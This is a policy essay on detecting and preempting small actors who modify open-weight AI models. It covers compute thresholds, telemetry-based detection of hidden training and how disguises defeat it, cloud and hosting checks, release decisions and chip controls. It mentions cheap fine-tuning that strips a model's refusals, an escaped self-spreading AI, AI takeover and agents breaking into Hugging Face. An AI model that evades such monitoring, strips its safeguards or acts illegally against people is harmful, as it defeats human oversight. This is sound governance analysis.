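Monitoring the largest developers can show that a dangerous ability is coming, but not who will misuse it. To find a small project before it does harm, the authorities would need some trace of it, such as a purchase of chips, an unusual electricity load, a cloud account or a file on a public website. Startups leave most of these traces, but someone who modifies a model on a home computer may leave almost none.

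### Lower thresholds

The most detailed proposal for lower thresholds comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligent AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues reason that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public, but could still prevent large modifications.

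The treaty would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to keep it in a registered facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, a cluster that size would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and almost five years to reach 10^24. The limit on unregistered hardware therefore helps enforce the limits on training.

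The table applies these rules to training runs from earlier sections.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Under the proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 30 billion active weights on 100 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^19 | $34 | Allowed without notice |
| Fine-tune Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens | 6.2 × 10^19 | $120 | Allowed without notice |
| Train a 3-billion-weight protein model | 5.7 × 10^21 | $11,000 | Allowed without notice |
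| Train the same protein model for as long as ESM-2 | About 1.9 × 10^22 | $36,000 | Needs approval |
| Largest fine-tuning run for $1 million | 5.3 × 10^23 | $1 million | Banned |

The treaty would cover the $1 million fine-tuning run but not the $34 one, which uses less than 1/500 of the compute that triggers monitoring. The $1 million run would also be hard to do in secret. It would take 2.6 years on 16 H100s, so anyone who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger cluster, which the treaty would require them to register.

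Thresholds this low would cover well-funded startups and the kind of attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss, one with a seven-figure budget. But they would miss the fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals or restores filtered knowledge about viruses, which researchers have done for less than $200 in computing.

The limits would also have to keep falling as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 could do the work of sixteen of today's H100s two and a half years from now, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They propose restricting research on AI algorithms instead. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), deliberately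 excludes personal computers from its inspection scheme because including them would be very expensive and would burden people who pose very little risk.

### Harmful work can need less compute than harmless work

Even a much lower limit would fail if harmful projects used no more compute than ordinary ones. In *Small models, big threats*, written for the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) tested this by estimating the compute behind four kinds of harmful campaign: an email fraud against a company with about 1,000 employees, a network of fake accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets about Brexit, the production of 100,000 fake nude images, and phone scams using cloned voices.

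Puri divided each campaign into the texts, images and sounds that a model would have to generate, and measured the compute for each on a V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip. Puri repeated the calculation for many combinations of assumed model and campaign sizes. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough even for the highest estimates.

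These estimates all assume models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that such models can carry out the campaigns well. The estimates also cover fraud, propaganda and sexual extortion, not weapons, but someone seeking advice on a weapon would need far fewer tokens than someone sending thousands of emails.

Puri compares the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI, including predicting the structures of 559 proteins and transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre, and reports that all five needed more compute than any of the campaigns. This is plausible for the protein predictions but apparently not for the smallest uses. A model with 7 billion weights would use 2 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^6), or about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, to write 10,000 fraudulent emails of 300 tokens each. Puri puts the protein predictions at 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, but the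 call centre at only 10^13 to 10^14.

A compute threshold can separate dangerous projects from harmless ones only if the dangerous ones mostly use more compute. Here the two overlap, so a limit low enough to prevent the email fraud would also prohibit the protein research. No threshold solves this, because the amount of compute depends on the size of a job and not on its purpose.

### Recognising training from power use and chip readings

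Inspectors could instead look at what chips are doing. Training and inference produce different patterns of power use, because only training updates the weights. Three teams have tried to recognise training from these patterns.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Its data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured current with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 chip, because an operator could falsify the chip's own readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to study a meter on the power supply to a whole facility.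 All three studies also tested attempts to disguise training.

| Study | Where the reading comes from | No disguise | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own counters, once a second | 98.9% of training recognised; 3.1% of other work wrongly flagged | 43% recognised |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on one chip's power cables | 97% of recordings correctly sorted into training, inference and other work | 48–88% recognised; at least 98% with an added rule |
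| Kimpson and colleagues | A meter on the whole facility (simulated) | At least 96% of training recognised; 1% false alarms | 27% recognised in five minutes; 87% over a day |

These results are good, but every method requires inspectors to find the chips first and then install a meter or secure the chips' readings against tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp think their probe would probably need continuous monitoring on site. Rahman and Tajdari included gaming chips in their tests, but note that proposals for AI governance generally leave out consumer hardware.

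The methods also suit large runs better than small ones. At facility level, the pattern comes mostly from thousands of chips pausing together to exchange results. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single chip, the rhythm of training changed its power draw by only about 0.4%. Their simulated data centre had four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background even when its operator was innocent, so they calibrated the detector to disregard such runs. That makes sense for finding a hidden frontier model, but it means the detector would also disregard a small actor's fine-tuning.

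Disguises are expensive for large developers but not for small ones. In a small test, the disguise that worked best against the facility meter required 93% more compute to reach the same result. That extra compute could cost a frontier developer hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would add only $32 to the $34 fine-tuning run.

A compute threshold also requires measuring how much training took place, not just recognising that it happened. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same team, reports that power readings only weakly limit that amount when an operator is trying to hide computation.

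### Many small sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold by spreading the work over clusters too small to register. Rahman thinks regulators could still find such a project, but not by limiting internet speeds, which would burden everyone, or by monitoring traffic, which reveals too little.

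The main countermeasure would be a register of AI chips with location checks. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay would set a maximum distance from each server, since no signal travels faster than light. Most existing chips lack the necessary features, so the register would be incomplete while they remain in use. Rewards for whistleblowers would work immediately. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and by May 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. Rahman also recommends investigating large purchases and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice, as the United States and Russia did with each other's nuclear sites.

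These measures work because a project with many sites needs a lot of chips and people. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip should remain useful even when developers split their work among small clusters. Rahman rates both the register and whistleblowing as highly effective against non-state actors, but Rahman's scenarios involve a well-resourced developer rather than an individual with a gaming card.

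Rahman suggests requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast chip memory, even if its computing speed is below the limit. This could reveal some small actors who never train anything. Kimi K3's weights take up more memory than that, so anyone who kept the whole model in the memory of their own AI chips would have to register. People could still run the smaller Kimi K2.6, or any model that fits on a gaming card, without registering. The rule would therefore make private use of the strongest open-weight models easier to find only until smaller models became as capable.

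### Checks by cloud companies

Small actors who rent chips must go through a company, which could check who they are. Banks already check their customers to prevent money laundering. Ansari describes a version in which a cloud company would confirm a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such checks for customers whose compute exceeds a set amount, and would require companies to refuse unverified customers and report suspicious activity.

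*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies work out each customer's total compute from their billing and usage records and report it to the US government twice a year. A customer who rented 32 H100s for a week to run Kimi K3 would use at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/5,000 of California's threshold. The report could also arrive months after the job had finished.

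Checking every customer's identity would avoid the problem of choosing a threshold, but it wouldn't show what they plan to do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that companies could search automatically for signs of misuse and open a customer's logs only after a very precise test raises an alarm. This is feasible when the cloud company runs the model, but much harder when a customer rents bare chips and runs private software on them. The paper also suggests that misuse probably wouldn't require enough inference compute to look unusual, which is consistent with Puri's estimates.

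Identity checks would probably help more after an attack than before one. Investigators who traced malicious software to a rented server could learn who had rented it, and the risk of being identified might deter some criminals. The checks would not affect people who own their hardware, and a customer turned away by one company can try another, perhaps in a different country.

### Checks by download sites and fine-tuning services

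Sites that host models could check uploaded files for dangerous modifications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can use their terms of service to remove models modified for harmful purposes. According to *Monet* (2026), a study of image generators adapted for harmful services, Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports to decide what to remove.

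Hugging Face can act quickly on a clear report. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports finding a model file that contained hidden malware, which Hugging Face removed within two days of the researchers' report. A moderator can confirm malware by examining what a file does when someone opens it, but deciding whether a model gives unusually good advice about weapons would take specialist tests that few moderators could run or judge.

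Removing a model also doesn't remove its copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models without safeguards on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people had repackaged each one in compressed form 2.4 times on average. Moderators would have to work faster, since publishers added about 89 original models a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

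The same data suggest that sites could still make these models harder to find. Three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies, so a site could slow the spread of such copies by acting against a few accounts. Programs built on the models are also easier to judge than the models, because their descriptions often reveal what they are for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub and classified 25% as openly malicious. A site could remove those without testing any model, but this would not affect someone who downloads a model, changes it and never publishes the result.

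Companies that fine-tune models for customers are in a better position, because they can examine the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent all three and asked it to score each job's danger from 0 to 10. The agent audited five harmless jobs and eight harmful ones whose data passed ordinary content filters, 20 times each. With the cut-off set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught harmful jobs 56.2% of the time.

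That 1% is a single mistake in 100 audits of harmless jobs. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the same agent caught only 6.2%. Some of its apparent mistakes were partly correct, since harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The method could be useful for a company that offers fine-tuning of open-weight models on its own servers, but a small actor can avoid the check by renting a chip and training the model itself.

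### Detection from the harm itself

Victims sometimes discover a project that no regulator knew about. The Hugging Face break-in and the ransomware program that ESET found both came to light because someone noticed an attack or its software. Such detection doesn't depend on the project's size, and it leads investigators to someone who has done something harmful, or at least suspicious, rather than someone who has merely used a computer. Puri lists better reporting of AI incidents as one alternative to compute limits.

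Investigating offences after they happen works best against people who offend repeatedly. If the police have an independent 5% chance of identifying a fraudster after each offence, they have a 64% chance of identifying him within twenty offences (1 − 0.95^20). An escaped AI that spread like a computer worm would give investigators similar repeated chances. Someone planning a single attack with a biological weapon may commit no earlier offence that anyone would notice. The police might still learn of the plan without AI monitoring, from a friend, a supplier or an attempt to buy materials.

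### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Any method that screens a large number of small projects will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose there are 100,000 projects and ten are dangerous. A detector that catches 96% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 0.96 × 10, or about ten, dangerous projects and 0.01 × 99,990, or about 1,000, harmless ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

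dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of projects that are dangerous, d is the share of dangerous projects that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless projects that it flags. In this example the result is just under 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

The example overstates what the detector can do, because its two rates come from Kimpson and colleagues' facility meter, which detects training, not danger. If half of the harmless projects were training a model for some ordinary reason, a detector like theirs would correctly flag about 48,000 of them as training and wrongly flag another 500 that were not. The fine-tuning check by Egler and colleagues tests for harmful intent, but at its measured rates it would find only five or six of the ten dangerous projects and still flag 1,000 harmless ones.

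Screening could still work with a thousand false alarms. If each took an investigator two days, nine people could deal with them in a year, and any government could afford nine investigators to prevent ten serious attacks. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave only about ten harmless projects and nine dangerous ones flagged. But the checks would probably not be independent, because a security researcher's work on malicious software may trigger both. An investigator might also find a modified model on a suspect's computer and still be unable to tell what its owner meant to do with it.

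### The cost to privacy and research

Some kinds of monitoring are less intrusive than others. Rahman and Tajdari emphasise that their chip readings reveal nothing about a model's weights, training data or purpose, so a data centre could share them without exposing its customers' secrets. But such readings can't be used to tell a medical model from a dangerous one. That would require examining data, prompts or the model itself. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* notes that even simple identity checks have met objections that they conflict with privacy law.

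The MIRI treaty shows how heavily low thresholds could burden researchers. Its monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP. At the rental price used earlier, that much computing costs about $19,000, which many university groups could afford. Before a run of that size, a group would have to let officials examine all its code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The group could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, but someone would have to decide which projects qualified.

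Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They reply that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people could end up controlling the world's most powerful technology. That argument is strongest for large clusters, where someone might build such a system. It is much weaker for monitoring people who fine-tune small models, and a government would need access to their private computers to monitor them at home.

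## What can preemptive action target if small projects stay hidden?

Someone who modifies a model at home may leave no trace before doing harm. But that person still needs a developer to publish a capable model and a company to sell chips, and any attack has to get past the victims' defences. Governments and companies can act at each of these points without knowing who the attacker is.

### Deciding before release

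Small actors cannot afford to train a strong general-purpose model, so they modify models from a few well-funded developers. When one of those developers decides not to publish a model's weights, it prevents every modification that outsiders might have made, including those nobody would have found.

Developers of open-weight models have to make decisions before release because they cannot undo it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could restore the previous version because the model ran on its own servers. It cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

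The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 describes how a developer might make the decision. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do if a well-resourced attacker modified it, and how much harm society could absorb. The answers determine which of three zones the model falls into.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
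|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after malicious fine-tuning | Publishes the full weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra precautions by the developer and hosting sites | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers the model online while evaluating a release of the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line for a danger such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspends the release and re-evaluates the model |

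Under the framework, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because developers should assume that a professional team will remove the safeguards and republish the modified model for people with no technical skill.

Its weakness is that it leaves the decision to a "holistic judgment" by the developer, who may profit from the release. It also makes the threshold depend on how resilient the receiving society is, but published weights reach every country at once, so the threshold ought to suit the least prepared country. And it recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. Such models can still be good enough for a particular crime, so lighter checks make sense only if the danger comes from a model being more capable than all others.

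Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, others then got online access, and Z.ai published the weights last. Staging gives defenders a head start, but once the weights are public, attackers can do as much with the model as if Z.ai had published them on the first day.

### What if one developer still publishes?

A small actor needs only the best model that anyone has released. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. There is only about a 35% chance that all ten would hold back (0.9^10).

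If most developers keep their models closed, defenders mainly gain time. By Raschka's measurements, the best American open-weight model in early December 2026 was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot alone had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, small actors would have been delayed by at most 84 days, and probably less, since other Chinese models may fall between the two. That delay is useful if defenders have repairs ready to install, but it is much too short for them to prepare for a biological attack.

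Commercial decisions can also reduce the number of developers that publish open-weight models. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a 2026 newsletter article, Meta released its first closed model in April 2026, after years as the company most associated with open weights. But developers can reverse such decisions if their commercial interests change.

Government rules could work better than voluntary restraint, because each government can bind all the developers on its territory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an international agreement, modeled on the Biological Weapons Convention, not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. It argues that rival states share an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists. For instance, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after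 the Soviet Union collapsed, because unsecured material threatened both countries.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China and the United States, so an agreement between them would cover much of the supply. Compliance would be easy to check because public releases are visible to everyone, but a violation or a leak couldn't be undone. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. They don't think companies can keep weights from a superpower's spies without crippling their own research. They also think public release could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state.

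American policy in July 2026 had a different aim. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a possible US ban on Chinese open-weight models. He also describes reported meetings where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed how American open-weight developers could catch up with Chinese models. A ban would stop law-abiding companies from using Chinese models, but a criminal could still download one. Helping American developers catch up would make more strong models available.

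### The case for open weights

Withholding a model also denies it to everyone who would have used it well. By early August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in defence of publishing model weights. The letter argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep control of their own data. It concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

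Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed even though they offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not. Mowshowitz replies that the companies gave up nothing by signing, and that many of them sell products that would sell better if models were cheap. This may explain why they signed, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Releasing a model's weights has the benefit of allowing independent scrutiny. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Most published experiments on removing safeguards also used open-weight models. But many of those models had fewer than ten billion weights, so much of this research could continue if developers withheld only their most dangerous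 models.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker. A programmer can find a flaw by reading source code and submit a fix, but nobody can find one by directly reading a trillion model weights. Tse and colleagues also point out that a corrected model helps only the people who choose to install it.

The spread of power is the hardest benefit of open weights to replace. If a handful of companies own every strong model, they decide what everyone else may ask and can change the terms at any time. Open weights let people adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, run it without an internet connection, or keep medical records on their own premises.

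A narrower restriction would block fewer legitimate uses of open-weight models. A ban on releasing models with expert-level virology skills would still allow most uses, provided developers can separate those skills from general ability. Filtering the training data is the best available method, but the experiments described earlier suggest that a determined person can restore much of what it removes. If developers can't make the separation last, a narrow rule on biology would eventually cover every highly capable open-weight model and block many more legitimate uses.

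The letter doesn't address this case. Its argument about defence concerns hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. It does not mention biological weapons, against which defences take much longer to build.

### Limiting chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want different policies for states and for small actors. Between states, they expect a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to a dominant or uncontrollable AI would try to disable the project, starting with espionage and hidden sabotage of the training run. If those failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and in the extreme case resort to bombing. Because each state would expect this response, none would try to build such an AI.

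Preemption against very large projects needs a target at a known location whose owner has a lot to lose, such as a frontier data centre. A person with a gaming computer meets neither condition, so for small actors Hendrycks and colleagues would limit what people are able to do instead of trying to influence what they intend.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that record each chip, its buyer and any resale. The chips would check their own location, need regular permission to keep working, and shut down if someone moved or tampered with them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling without ending it.

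Such limits would hinder some small actors much more than others. Someone seeking advice on a weapon might have a model write a million tokens, about as much text as ten books. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 103 billion active weights, would need 2 × (1.03 × 10^11) × 10^6, or about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. At Moonshot's price, that output costs $10. The thousand agents in the earlier example would use about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year and cost $16 million. If chip controls made computing ten times as expensive, the advice would cost $100 and the agents would cost $160 million a year, more than almost any criminal group could pay.

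Memory requirements change this conclusion slightly. Chip controls could keep an individual from getting the cluster needed for Kimi K3, but a smaller model that fits on a gaming card might be good enough, and millions of people already own such cards. Limits on chips are therefore a reasonable precaution against mass hacking or an escaped AI that needs thousands of copies of itself, but they offer little protection against someone who needs only a few good answers.

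Chip controls may affect small actors more through the developers they depend on than directly. On 19 November 2026 the United States closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, though many American companies are exempt.

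*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. If small actors could get models only from Moonshot, and each release came as close to the frontier as before, the average lag would grow by about three months. Less computing power might also make each model weaker and lengthen the lag further.

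Other publishers would shorten it again. Z.ai trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. American developers can publish as before. The rule probably slows the supply of strong open-weight models without stopping it. BIS (2026), the US agency that issued the rule, says its purpose is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing export limits.

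### Defences that don't depend on finding the attacker

Safeguards that apply to everyone can also stop people nobody has noticed. Someone who gets excellent advice on a biological weapon from a private model still has to obtain materials. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers, and Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks of the ordered sequences as a further safeguard. A company can stop a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer used AI.

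Hacking has no comparable physical step, so protection depends on how quickly people find and repair flaws. Defenders need capable models for this work. The developer of a closed model can give access to trusted organisations, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but most hospitals and small businesses will not be among them. An open release reaches everyone who wants the model, including attackers. Tse and colleagues accept that open release lowers the overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than attackers adopt the model.

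Giving vetted defenders access before a wider release is a sensible compromise, but the head start has to be long enough for the work they need to do. Two weeks may be enough for a large software company to fix its own products, but few hospitals could install all the updates in that time.

Developers of closed models can also give verified virologists more help than they give anonymous users, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. This reduces the downside of keeping such models closed, because the scientists who most need a dangerous ability can still use it.

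### Watching everyone

Release controls may fail, and some attacks may have no good defence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) considers what options would then remain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial, and some have done moderate harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

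Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people have diverse motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

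An open-weight model that could guide an ordinary person through building a weapon capable of killing millions would be what Bostrom calls a "black ball" if the materials were easy to get. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a technology and could not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

Reducing the number of willing attackers would help little. Nobody knows how destructive each could be, so nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom suggests treating each power of ten as roughly equally likely. If the number needed could lie anywhere across six powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers removes only log₁₀(2)/6, or 5%, of the risk. Across three powers of ten, it removes 10%. By the same reasoning, a system that found half of all dangerous small projects might halve losses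 from fraud but would reduce the risk of devastation by only 5% to 10%.

Bostrom concludes that protection against black balls in general would require governments to intercept nearly everyone who starts preparing an attack. In one illustration, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings in real time and alert an officer to suspicious activity. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person a year, covering eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, less than 1% of the world's output. The system would reveal even fine-tuning done at home, because the cameras would record whatever people typed.

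Bostrom grants that such a system could protect tyrants from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to be unconventional. A world government with the power to require it everywhere could fall into the wrong hands, and there would be no rival state left as an example of a better way. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He also describes milder measures against particular threats, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else.

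Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis more seriously but contrasts it with a "Friendly World", in which catastrophic abilities of this kind are extremely unlikely to appear. Nielsen adds that vulnerability depends partly on circumstances people can change. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems fight it. Markets supply too little protection because its benefits go to everyone, so Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their products cause, including harm from open models they release.

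Open-weight AI also differs from Bostrom's example in a way that favours milder measures. An easy recipe for a bomb would be hard to keep secret because other scientists could work it out by thinking, whereas a developer without access to a model's weights has to spend millions of dollars on training, using chips that inspectors can count. Controlling what a few developers publish would be far cheaper, and far less dangerous to freedom, than watching eight billion people. This advantage will shrink as better algorithms make training cheaper, and it does not apply to models that are already public.

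Byrnes also thinks people are unlikely to carry out his extreme options, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI or letting a friendly one act without human permission. His reasons are that safe and sufficiently powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people would hesitate to use them aggressively, and a flawed attempt could be disastrous. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that an AI that broke the law to defend people could provoke a public backlash, and might then have to take over the world itself to keep operating. Measures this drastic make sense only if ordinary defences are bound to fail, which nobody has shown for the models that small actors can run today.

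### Waiting for a limited disaster

In the Astral Codex Ten post described earlier, Scott Alexander, by contrast, treats the unpopularity of preventive measures as a reason not to spend political effort on banning open-weight models now, even though he expects such models to prove unsustainable in the long run. He expects governments to act readily after a first shock, so he considers preemptive action worth the effort only where waiting for that shock would be too late.

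A takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test, but hacking doesn't, because it could cost billions of dollars without threatening civilisation. Alexander thinks, with less confidence, that bioterrorism also fails the test. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax don't spread widely. Alexander also thinks open-weight supporters deserve the chance to show that their defences work, given how much freedom is at stake.

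Alexander is probably right about hacking. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, partly because a median is a poor measure of the risk from rare disasters. If 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed a million people, the median death toll would be zero, but the average would be 10,000. A single competent attacker with a contagious agent could cause the large disaster first.

Bostrom adds a reason to doubt that governments will act in time even after a clear warning. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A new vulnerability might leave hours or days to respond, while a system to control it could take years to build.

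Events in 2026 partly support Alexander. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in an emergency. The bill applies to large developers that governments could already see, but Mowshowitz points out that it does not cover open-weight models, because nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

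A ban after the shock would also come too late for any model that is already public, but a developer who holds back a model can still publish it later, once tests show that it is safe enough or better defences make it so. So even someone who agrees with Alexander that a general ban is not yet worth fighting for has good reason to want developers to hold back a model when they don't know whether it could help a novice cause a pandemic.
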